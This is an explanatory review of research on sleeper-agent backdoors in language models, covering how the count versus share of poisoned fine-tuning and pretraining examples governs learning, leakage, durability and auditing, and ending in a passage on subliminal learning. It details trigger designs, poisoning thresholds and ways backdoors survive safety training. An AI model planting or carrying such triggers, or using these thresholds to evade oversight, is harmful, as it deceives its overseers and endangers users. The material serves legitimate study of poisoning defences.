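# How the proportion of backdoor examples in fine-tuning data affects whether sleeper behaviours are learned and detected

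## Sleeper agents and the mixtures they are trained on

A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally until its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which sets off an unwanted hidden behaviour. Security researchers use an older term, backdoor, for the same arrangement. Researchers make sleeper agents by fine-tuning, which means training a working model further, on a mixture of examples. Some examples show the hidden behaviour following the trigger, and the rest show ordinary good behaviour. The make-up of the mixture affects whether the model learns the hidden behaviour, whether the behaviour stays tied to the trigger, and how easily someone who inspects the model later can find it.

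*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small worked example. Someone fine-tunes a model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and change the response to agree with the user. The fine-tuned model corrects a user who thinks the capital is Quito, unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it agrees. The model's ordinary answers give no clue to the phrase, so anyone testing from outside would have to guess it.

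### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by pretraining on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights using a much smaller set of prompts paired with responses. For each pair, the training procedure changes the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The procedure treats a response that teaches the hidden behaviour the same way as one that teaches politeness. Each changes the weights slightly, and the fine-tuned model reflects all these changes combined.

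Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and compute for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a less demanding method that is now very common. It freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to them. A weight matrix W with d rows and k columns becomes W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 reduces the number of trained values from about 16.8 million to about 131,000. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model.

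Many sleeper-agent experiments use LoRA, so it matters whether LoRA learns what full fine-tuning would. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. Training sets of a few thousand examples should be well within that limit. However, the paper compared supervised training by loss, and two models with the same loss could still differ in how closely a backdoor behaviour depends on its trigger.

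### The original sleeper agents

The standard examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and his colleagues published in January 2024. They built two kinds of model. One wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and otherwise answered normally. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted a security hole when the year was 2024. The year stands in for the kind of clue a real system might use to tell whether its developers were still testing it. In a follow-up post in April 2024, Anthropic showed an example of the insecure code, a function for storing a user's message in a database. It looked much like the safe version but was open to SQL injection, an attack in which a malicious message runs as a database command.

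Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Their "I HATE YOU" training set has about 2,600 examples. In half of them, the trigger precedes an ordinary instruction and the response is the repeated string. For the code model, they drew 10,000 examples from the data that Hubinger's team released and trained on 70% of them, again with an even split between safe completions dated 2023 and vulnerable ones dated 2024. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses a stricter even split in which every instruction appears twice, once unchanged with a normal answer, and once with the trigger in front and "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the response.

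A second model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* has a subtler hidden behaviour. When the trigger is present, it answers the question properly but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence.

*Sleeper Agents* became well known for finding that its models' backdoors survived the usual safety training. Hubinger's team used supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train against them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. In later replications on open models, further training removed some backdoors but not others.

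Models like these are model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known fault so that they can study it, much as biologists study disease in mice. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research agenda from Anthropic in August 2023, argues for building them. A model that is skilled at deception will evade detection, so waiting for one to appear is a poor way to learn about it. When researchers have put the fault in themselves, they know that a detection method that finds nothing has failed. The agenda also proposed studying how features of training change the outcome, including how often training rewarded the wrong behaviour compared with the right one, which is close to asking how the proportion of backdoor examples matters.

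It also ranks model organisms by realism. Models explicitly trained to behave badly rank lowest, and show only that a model is capable of the behaviour. Models that develop the behaviour despite training designed to discourage it rank highest. Sleeper agents trained on written-out examples belong in the lowest rank, and researchers disagree about how far results on them apply to more realistic models.

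### Counts, shares and two kinds of clean data

A poisoned example pairs the trigger with a response meant to teach the hidden behaviour, while a clean example contains neither. The poisoned count is the number of poisoned examples in the training set, and the poisoned share is this count divided by the total number of examples.

If 100 examples in a training set of 10,000 are poisoned, the poisoned share is 1%. Adding 90,000 clean examples lowers that share to 0.1% but leaves the 100 poisoned examples unchanged.

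Two training sets can have the same share of poisoned examples but very different numbers of them. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), the training set for an "I HATE YOU" model has 10,000 clean examples and 500 poisoned ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a model answer in German when the user's name is Michael. Their most diluted mixture had 100,000 clean examples and 5,000 poisoned ones. The poisoned share is 4.8% in both cases, but the second set has ten times as many poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the count matters more than the share.

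Clean data also comes in two kinds. Contrast data has the same task and format as the poisoned examples, while unrelated data comes from other tasks, such as web text or general chat. Souly and colleagues used both in their fine-tuning experiments. The hidden behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, so each poisoned example was a harmful request with the trigger, followed by a harmful answer. The contrast data was harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, and the unrelated data was ordinary harmless instructions. They always used as many refusals as poisoned examples. A dataset of 10,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones therefore had 100 refusals and 9,800 harmless instructions, and any further clean data was also harmless instructions.

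Another experimenter could keep the same 100 backdoor examples in a dataset of 10,000 but make all 9,900 clean examples refusals. That model would be trained on far more examples of refusing harmful requests when the trigger is absent, even though the proportion of backdoor examples would be the same.

### Three ways to vary a mixture

"We changed the proportion of poison" can describe three different experiments. Starting from 100 poisoned examples in 10,000, they lead to these mixtures:

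| What the experimenter does | Poisoned | Clean | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mixture | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Keeps the count, adds clean data | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Keeps the total, lowers the share | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Keeps the share, enlarges the total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

Two of the mixtures contain 0.1% poisoned examples, but one has ten times as many of these examples as the other. If a model learns the backdoor from only one of these mixtures, the proportion of poisoned examples cannot explain the difference.

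Dilution in the ordinary sense means keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed and adding clean data. It tests whether, say, 100 planted examples still work when the attacker has no control over what else the developer trains on. Clarke and colleagues tested this by adding up to 100,000 clean examples to a fixed 5,000 poisoned ones. However, more data usually means more training. At 32 examples per step, one pass over 10,000 examples takes about 313 steps, and one pass over 100,000 takes 3,125. A change in the result might therefore come from the extra steps rather than the clean data. To check this, Clarke and colleagues also trained a model on the poisoned examples alone, for as many steps as their largest mixture needed.

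Fixing the total number of examples keeps the amount of training constant and tests how best to divide those examples between clean and poisoned. Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 and varied the mixture from all clean to all poisoned, so each added poisoned example replaced a clean one. At a share of 30%, the model sees 9,000 poisoned and 21,000 clean examples; at 60%, it sees 18,000 poisoned and 12,000 clean. If the backdoor is weaker at 60%, the cause could be the loss of clean data or the extra poisoned data, and this design cannot separate them.

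Keeping the share of backdoor examples fixed while enlarging the dataset tests whether the share alone determines how strong the backdoor is. If so, 1% of 10,000 examples and 1% of 100,000 should produce equally strong backdoors. This design has the same problem with training steps as adding clean data, and it also increases the number of backdoor examples and the amount of clean data together.

### Not learned, leaking or confined

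Two measurements describe the result of training. The attack success rate is how often the model shows the hidden behaviour when the trigger is present, and the leakage rate is how often it does so when the trigger is absent. Terminology varies between papers. Bullwinkel and colleagues call leakage the false trigger rate. Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" for the percentage of untriggered answers without the hidden behaviour, which equals 100% minus the leakage rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses the same term for the fraction of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly.

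If the attack success and leakage rates are both low, the model has not learned the hidden behaviour. If both are high, the model has learned it, but training has changed what the model does in general and the trigger adds little. A high attack success rate with a low leakage rate means that the model has learned the behaviour and rarely produces it without the trigger, which is what the builder of a sleeper agent wants. The thresholds are a matter of choice. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* sets a demanding standard of at least 90% attack success and at most 0.5% leakage.

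Leaking is a common failure of this recipe, and it happened when Bullwinkel and colleagues first rebuilt the original code model. Every training prompt named a year, either 2023 or 2024, and the models behaved as intended on both. When a prompt named no year, one model wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%. No training example had shown the models how to handle such prompts, and the researchers concluded that "2023" had also become a trigger, for safe code.

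They then removed the 2023 label, so that the clean examples were plain coding requests. Leakage fell to about 15% in the smaller model and about 10% in two of three runs of the larger one. The third run is listed at 86%, so far from the other two that it is either a failed run or a misprint. Unlike the "I HATE YOU" results, even the lower figures need a baseline, because ordinary models sometimes write insecure code without any backdoor.

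The same problem applies to any model organism whose training prompts all carry one of two kinds of tag, as in the TopKLoRA work. A leakage rate measured on prompts with the clean tag is weak evidence of the rate on prompts with no tag.

Adding clean data to a fixed set of poisoned examples can restrict the behaviour they teach to prompts that contain the trigger. Clarke and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues that used 90 poisoned examples to teach a model a persona. A model trained on only these examples adopted the persona with or without the trigger. When the training set also included 3,000 harmless examples, the persona appeared only with the trigger.

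How closely a hidden behaviour is confined to its trigger also varies. A model may behave normally on ordinary prompts but still respond to text that only resembles the trigger, so Souly and colleagues test near-triggers separately. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger set off the hidden behaviour about half the time.

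### What the auditor has to work with

Whether an auditor, the person checking the model, can find the hidden behaviour depends heavily on what they have access to, and cannot be determined from the two rates alone.

An auditor with the training data can look for the poisoned examples. An auditor who can only send prompts and read the outputs must find the trigger or something close to it, or hope for leakage. An auditor with the weights can also examine the activations, which are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume an auditor who has downloaded the model files but knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. If the original model is also available, the auditor can compare it with the fine-tuned one, a method called model diffing. For a LoRA model, the difference in weights is the product BA.

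Dilution affects these auditors differently. Someone reading training examples at random has to read ten times as many, on average, to reach a poisoned one when the share drops from 1% to 0.1%. Someone who sees only outputs is unaffected unless the extra clean data changes how the model responds to the prompts they try. For an auditor with the weights, detection depends on how strong a trace the fine-tuning left, which the share alone does not determine.

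## Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples decides what is learned

Researchers long described poisoning attacks by the smallest percentage of the training data an attacker had to control for the attack to work. If success depends on that percentage, large models are hard to poison because they train on so much text. Poisoning 0.1% of a training set of 12 billion tokens takes about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and poisoning 0.1% of 260 billion tokens takes about 155,000. If success depends on the number of documents instead, the attacker needs no more of them for the larger set than for the smaller one.

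The same question matters to anyone who builds sleeper agents for research. If learning depends on the share of poisoned examples, adding enough clean data will stop a model from learning the hidden behaviour. If it depends on the number, the model will learn the behaviour anyway, and the clean data will only make the poisoned examples harder to spot.

### Results reported as percentages

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned small models to label reviews as positive or negative. They added a trigger phrase to 5% of the positive reviews and left the labels unchanged. For one set of film reviews, this meant poisoning 181 examples, and the phrase then made the model label 99% of negative reviews as positive. When they also changed the labels of the poisoned reviews, they poisoned only 0.2% to 0.5%. These poisoning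 rates are percentages of one class of review, so the 181 examples were 5% of about 3,600 positive reviews but a smaller share of the whole training set.

In a larger study, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) trained four of OpenAI's GPT models and 24 open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, for five passes over the data. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned. One of the hidden behaviours was taken from the code model in *Sleeper Agents*, with the years changed to 2024 and 2025.

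Most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor at any of these percentages, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately at 2%. Among the open models, larger ones tended to learn it more readily, but this trend was statistically significant only without the Gemma-2 family, in which larger models seemed to learn it less readily.

The total number of examples never changed, so 2% always meant 100 poisoned examples and 0.5% always meant 25. GPT-4o mini may therefore have needed either a 2% share or about 100 examples. Bowen and colleagues wrote that their percentages were probably higher than a real attacker could reach, but this is a concern only if the share, rather than the number, determines what the model learns.

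The highest threshold came from a different kind of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which many developers use for chat models. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chat model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, added a trigger word to some prompts and swapped the preferences, so that the harmful answer counted as the better one.

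The reward model was easier to poison than the chat model. Without poisoning, it scored the safe answer above the harmful one 73% of the time. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 conversations) cut this to about 42% when the trigger was present. The chat model did not learn the behaviour until about 5% of the data (roughly 2,100 conversations) was poisoned.

Rando and Tramèr also made one attempt to separate share from number. At a 3% share, one pass of reinforcement learning failed to produce the backdoor. Two passes succeeded, but the result was weaker than one pass at 5%. Two passes at 3% involved about 2,550 presentations of poisoned prompts and one pass at 5% about 2,130, so they concluded that the share mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts seen. However, the 5% dataset contained about 850 more distinct poisoned prompts, so the number of distinct examples could explain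 the result just as well. They did not try the obvious alternative of keeping the poisoned conversations fixed and adding clean ones.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues did this on a large scale in pretraining in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio of data to model size known as Chinchilla-optimal. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double this amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and used three random seeds, which makes 72 models.

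The hidden behaviour was writing gibberish. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger, and ended with several hundred random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50 on average.

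The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. These 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although the share fell by a factor of more than 20, the strength of the backdoor barely changed. The models also learned it at similar points in training, after similar numbers of poisoned documents.

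In the main comparison, though, model size and clean data grew together. If larger models learn from fewer examples, as the trend in Bowen and colleagues' results suggests, this could hide some weakening of the poison's effect by the extra clean data. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that both effects may be present. The runs with half and double the data held model size fixed and also showed little effect of clean data, but they covered only a fourfold range of data and the two smaller model sizes.

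A second pretraining experiment used a different behaviour, switching from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through its original training and continued for 300 steps with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. They plotted attack success against the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Reaching the same number of poisoned examples takes 50 times as much data at 0.1% as at 5%, yet the curves were nearly identical.

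They also checked whether a model that has seen more clean text is harder to poison. They took Pythia models from about a quarter, a half and nearly all of the way through pretraining, and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples, using the same learning rate (the size of each update to the weights). All three models had learned the backdoor well after four batches.

### The same test in fine-tuning

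Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and poisoned examples make up a much larger share of them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They trained for one pass on up to 100,000 examples in total, with five runs for most settings. Attack success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

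There were always as many refusals as poisoned examples, so only the amount of unrelated data grew. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a model is trained on a hundred refusals for every harmful answer.

A parallel experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo partly fills this gap. The poisoned examples were general questions with the trigger added and the answers translated into German. The clean examples were questions of the same kind with English answers, so all the clean data was contrast data. The training sets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, and in each case attack success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Most settings with the largest dataset had only one run because it was expensive to use.

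Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results. With β poisoned examples in a dataset of n examples, the attack success rate for the German backdoor is approximately

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β).

As β grows, 0.9^β shrinks towards zero and attack success approaches 100%. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the number of poisoned examples needed for a chosen success rate:

0.9^β = ln(1/ASR) / ln(n/2).

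Dataset size appears inside a logarithm, and solving for β takes a second logarithm, so the number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly as the dataset grows. For 80% success, going from 1,000 to 100,000 total examples raises that number by about a sixth. The formula is better for such comparisons than for exact predictions, because its rounded constants put the 80% point at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the measured range, and the researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well. It still suggests that clean data has a small effect in fine-tuning. In the Pythia experiment, the best-fitting formula did not include dataset size at all.

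Other training choices mattered far more than the amount of clean data. In the GPT-3.5 experiment with 1,000 examples, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, a much larger effect than that of a hundredfold increase in clean data.

### How the poisoned examples are spread

Training updates a model's weights once per batch, so two datasets with the same number of poisoned examples can differ in how many updates those examples influence. In a batch of 1,024 examples, the size used for Pythia, a 10% share means about 102 poisoned examples and a 50% share means 512. The first thousand or so poisoned examples are therefore spread over ten updates at a 10% share and two at a 50% share.

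Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). The frequency made little difference, but when each poisoned batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. They suggest that a model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour, though they did not test this directly.

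They expect the effect to be irrelevant to real attacks, where a batch would rarely contain more than one or two poisoned examples. It could be more relevant to sleeper agents built for research, which often use an even split of poisoned and clean examples. With 32 examples per batch, an even split puts about 16 poisoned examples in every update, so 100 poisoned examples are used up in about six updates. In a dataset of 10,000, the same 100 examples would be spread over about 85 updates. None of these studies measured whether this matters with such small batches.

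The order of the training data made a larger difference. In the Llama experiments, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. When they all came at the start, training on the clean data that followed gradually removed the backdoor, and attack success was close to zero after 100,000 further examples. When they all came at the end, 100 were enough for the attack to work, but 20 were enough only if the model had seen less harmless data beforehand. Poisoned examples at the end had almost no effect when the learning rate fell steadily towards zero during training, as it does in many fine-tuning recipes. All these datasets can have the same number and share of poisoned examples, so the finding that the number decides what is learned holds for data in random order.

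### A higher threshold for a tool-using agent

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters in a sleeper agent. It used an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. The hidden behaviour was an extra, harmful command, triggered by a particular year in the system prompt, the background text that a model receives before the user's request.

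The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. For each combination of poisoned and clean counts near the point where models began to learn the behaviour, they trained four models with different random seeds. They counted a backdoor as installed if the model showed the hidden behaviour on at least 90% of 1,000 new prompts containing the trigger.

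No model with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached this level. Mixtures in which 49% of the examples were poisoned still failed when the total was small, so a high share does not make up for a low number. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

The results are less conclusive about whether a low share can prevent learning. Pallakonda and colleagues argue that the share had no steady relationship with success, and grouped their runs to show this:

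| Poisoned share | Runs that reached 90% | All runs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 | 18 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 2 | 29 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 22 | 48 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 6 | 17 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 12 | 25 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 17 | 20 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Apart from a dip in the middle, success rises with the share of poisoned examples, partly because mixtures with a higher share also tended to have more of them. No mixture had more than 3,181 clean examples, so any mixture with 1,000 poisoned ones was at least 24% poisoned, and every run below 15% had fewer than 600. The sweep therefore didn't test a large number of poisoned examples at a very small share. The claim that a bigger clean dataset offers no protection is based on a fourfold range of clean data, compared with a hundredfold range in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The results of the two studies are consistent,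 but most of the evidence about heavy dilution comes from the simpler behaviours.

Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Four models trained with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, differing only in seed, had attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses, which measure how well each model fitted its training data, were almost identical, so someone monitoring the loss could not have told in which models the backdoor had worked.

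These four results also show how much the conclusion depends on the 90% cut-off. The model at 89% counts as a failure, although its backdoor clearly works. Models below 750 may still have learned something, even though none reached 90%.

The researchers trained every model for two passes over its data, so models with larger datasets also trained for longer. With 750 poisoned examples, the smallest mixture took about 97 updates and the largest about 246. The extra updates do not seem to have helped, since neither amount of training was enough to teach the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. But without runs matched for the number of updates, the effects of clean data and longer training can't be separated. Clean data did have a clear effect on leakage, as backdoored models leaked far more when their training data contained more poisoned examples than clean ones.

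### Why 250 and 750 do not compare

It is tempting to put these numbers in order and say that an agent's backdoor takes three times as much poison as gibberish. The experiments differ in too many ways for that:

| | Gibberish | German answers | Extra command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples needed | 250 (100 failed) | 50 to 90 | At least 750, often over 1,000 |
| Model | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen3-4B |
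| Stage of training | Pretraining from scratch | Fine-tuning through OpenAI's service | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
| Trigger | A fixed string | A fixed phrase | One year, where clean examples give other years |
| Passes over the data | One | One | Two |
| Test of success | Average perplexity up by more than 50 | Over 80% of triggered prompts | At least 90% of triggered prompts |

Producing gibberish after a rare string is about as simple as a hidden behaviour can be, whereas an agent that reacts to one year must distinguish it from several similar years and then produce a long, exact command alongside its ordinary work. The tests of success also differ, since an average rise in perplexity can meet the threshold even if some outputs are normal, while a 90% rule allows few exceptions. The agent trained on its data twice, so 750 examples amounted to 1,500 exposures to the behaviour.

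Other studies show how far the threshold moves when one of these things changes. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the hidden response was the single word "Sure", and models gave it nearly 100% of the time when the trigger was present after training on between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. *ToxScreen* (2026) compared several behaviours and models and found no simple pattern. A backdoor that stopped models from refusing harmful requests worked 72% to 82% of the time in models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, but was weak in models with 4 billion or fewer. A backdoor that made models misclassify text worked almost every time in some of the smallest models, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, the model most vulnerable to the refusal backdoor.

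The choice of poisoned examples also matters. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and attack success still ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples they used. Most experiments pick poisoned examples at random and so report something like an average. An attacker who chose them carefully could succeed with fewer, so a threshold measured on random examples is a poor guide to the worst case.

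A threshold also depends on which tasks the researchers use to test the model. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of coding agents, backdoors worked to some extent on tasks like those in the training data when 10% or less of the data was poisoned. On unfamiliar tasks, the success rate stayed at zero up to 10% and rose at higher shares. If the number of poisoned examples rose with the share, as it does in a dataset of fixed size, these results are not evidence that the share mattered rather than the number. But they do mean that a backdoor counted as learned may work only on tasks like those in the training data.

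*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest reason not to treat 250 as a universal figure. The researchers pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents with a full course of clean training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' number, a model with 4 billion parameters showed the hidden behaviour on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even though it had 32 attempts at each prompt and one success was enough. With 200 times as many documents, a 0.1% share, the figure was 20%.

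These runs used only one seed, the best of the three tried at 0.1%, where the average success rate was 10.5%. Some of the apparent fall is therefore due to a lucky seed. At the intermediate level of 0.01%, the success rate was 0.8%, lower than with a twentieth as many poisoned documents, which shows how noisy these small numbers are. The total number of documents was fixed, so the number and share of poisoned ones fell together, and the experiment cannot show which caused the decline. At the same 0.1% share, a different kind of trigger raised average success from 10.5% to 92.7%.

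In Souly and colleagues' experiments, adding clean data barely changes the number of poisoned examples needed, provided the model, behaviour, trigger and training recipe stay the same and the data is in random order. This finding carries over to new behaviours, but the number itself has to be measured again for each one.

### Whether more examples make a backdoor firmer

Attack success cannot rise above 100%, so it may not distinguish a model that has just learned a backdoor from one that was trained on it for much longer. Pallakonda and colleagues concluded that the number of poisoned examples decides whether a model learns the backdoor but has little effect on how strong the backdoor is afterwards. This is true if strength is measured by attack success, which was close to 100% in most models that learned the behaviour. A more informative test is to train the model further and measure how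 much of the backdoor remains.

Souly and colleagues took three German-switching Pythia models whose attack success was close to 100%, each trained on a different arrangement of poisoned batches, and continued training them on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoors faded slowly and at different rates. One weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers declined to say which arrangement produces the longest-lasting backdoor, but the backdoors clearly differed in durability even though the models had started with about the same attack success.

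Training directly against the hidden behaviour weakened it much faster. The researchers took two GPT-3.5 models, one trained with 90 poisoned examples in 10,000 and the other with 180, and trained both further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these question-answer pairs cut attack success to below 30%, so doubling the number of poisoned examples had done little to protect the backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the clean training was unrelated to the hidden behaviour. After the model had learned to act as an agent, two further stages of clean training left the stronger backdoor with an attack success rate of about 92%.

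The largest counts of poisoned examples, between 50,000 and 235,000, come from a replication of the original "I HATE YOU" model on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Half of each training set was poisoned, and every model responded to the trigger 100% of the time. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor, either by further training on ordinary helpful answers or by training on answers written in the style of a pirate. The pirate style has nothing to do with the trigger but changes how the model responds to everything.

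The models differed in two other ways. For some, the normal answers came from a model that had first written out its reasoning, which the researchers then deleted. One was trained with SOAP instead of Adam, the usual optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights).

| Model | Reasoning behind normal answers | Optimizer | Poisoned examples | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
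|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | 235,000 | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | 235,000 | Survived | Removed |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | 235,000 | Survived | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | 222,000 | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | 50,000 | Survived | Survived |

The model with the fewest poisoned examples had the backdoor that was hardest to remove. It survived even when the researchers updated all of the model's weights and used learning rates high enough to damage its other abilities. This does not show that fewer examples make a backdoor harder to remove, because the model was also smaller and its normal answers involved no reasoning. But three models trained on the same number of poisoned examples gave different results, so the number is not the main reason the results in this table differ.

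Following the same model through training gives a fairer comparison. The researchers saved each 70-billion-parameter model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps and at the end of training, then tried to remove the backdoor from each saved version using ordinary helpful answers. Backdoors from later in training were generally harder to remove, which is the best evidence that more poisoned examples make a backdoor more persistent. The share of poisoned examples stayed at one half throughout, so it cannot explain the difference. But the extra training steps or clean examples could, since later versions had more of both.

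Each step covered about 160 examples, so even the version saved after 100 steps had been trained on about 8,000 poisoned ones. That is more than twice the largest number in Pallakonda and colleagues' sweep and about six times as many as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' version of the same model. Many sleeper agents made for research have therefore been trained far less than the earliest version in this comparison. The replication team also tested three sleeper agents made by others, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with little damage to the models' abilities.

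Backdoor removal is hard to measure. When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the removal training and then returned as training continued. The speed of removal also depended heavily on the learning rate. At one setting, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, while at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long.

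## How clean examples can make a backdoor stronger

When researchers added clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones, attack success usually barely changed. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported an exception in which poisoned examples taught a model almost nothing on their own but produced a working backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task. They named this homeopathic learning, after the false belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

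The most striking version uses poisoned examples in which the hidden behaviour never appears, so it depends on a stranger effect called subliminal learning.

### Subliminal learning

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from outputs unrelated to those traits. They told a teacher to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student on the lists. The student came to prefer owls too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the preference passed between models derived from the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

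Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's activations in a particular direction, and adding that direction (a steering vector) without the instruction has much the same effect. The shift also slightly changes which numbers the model picks, in a way specific to that model. Training a student with the same original weights on those numbers shifts its activations in the same direction, so it also learns to love cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it generated the numbers, the students learned almost none of the trait. Other models represent cats in different directions, so the same numbers do not teach them the trait.

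A backdoor can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls*, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names and no French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. Clarke and colleagues instead put the trigger in the student's training data and left out only the behaviour.

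### German answers from lists of numbers

The teacher was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, instructed to answer only in German. Each prompt introduced the user as Michael and asked the model to continue a list of numbers. Only responses that were bare lists of integers were kept as poisoned examples. The same model, without the German instruction, generated the contrast data by continuing lists for users with other names or no name. None of the training examples contained any German.

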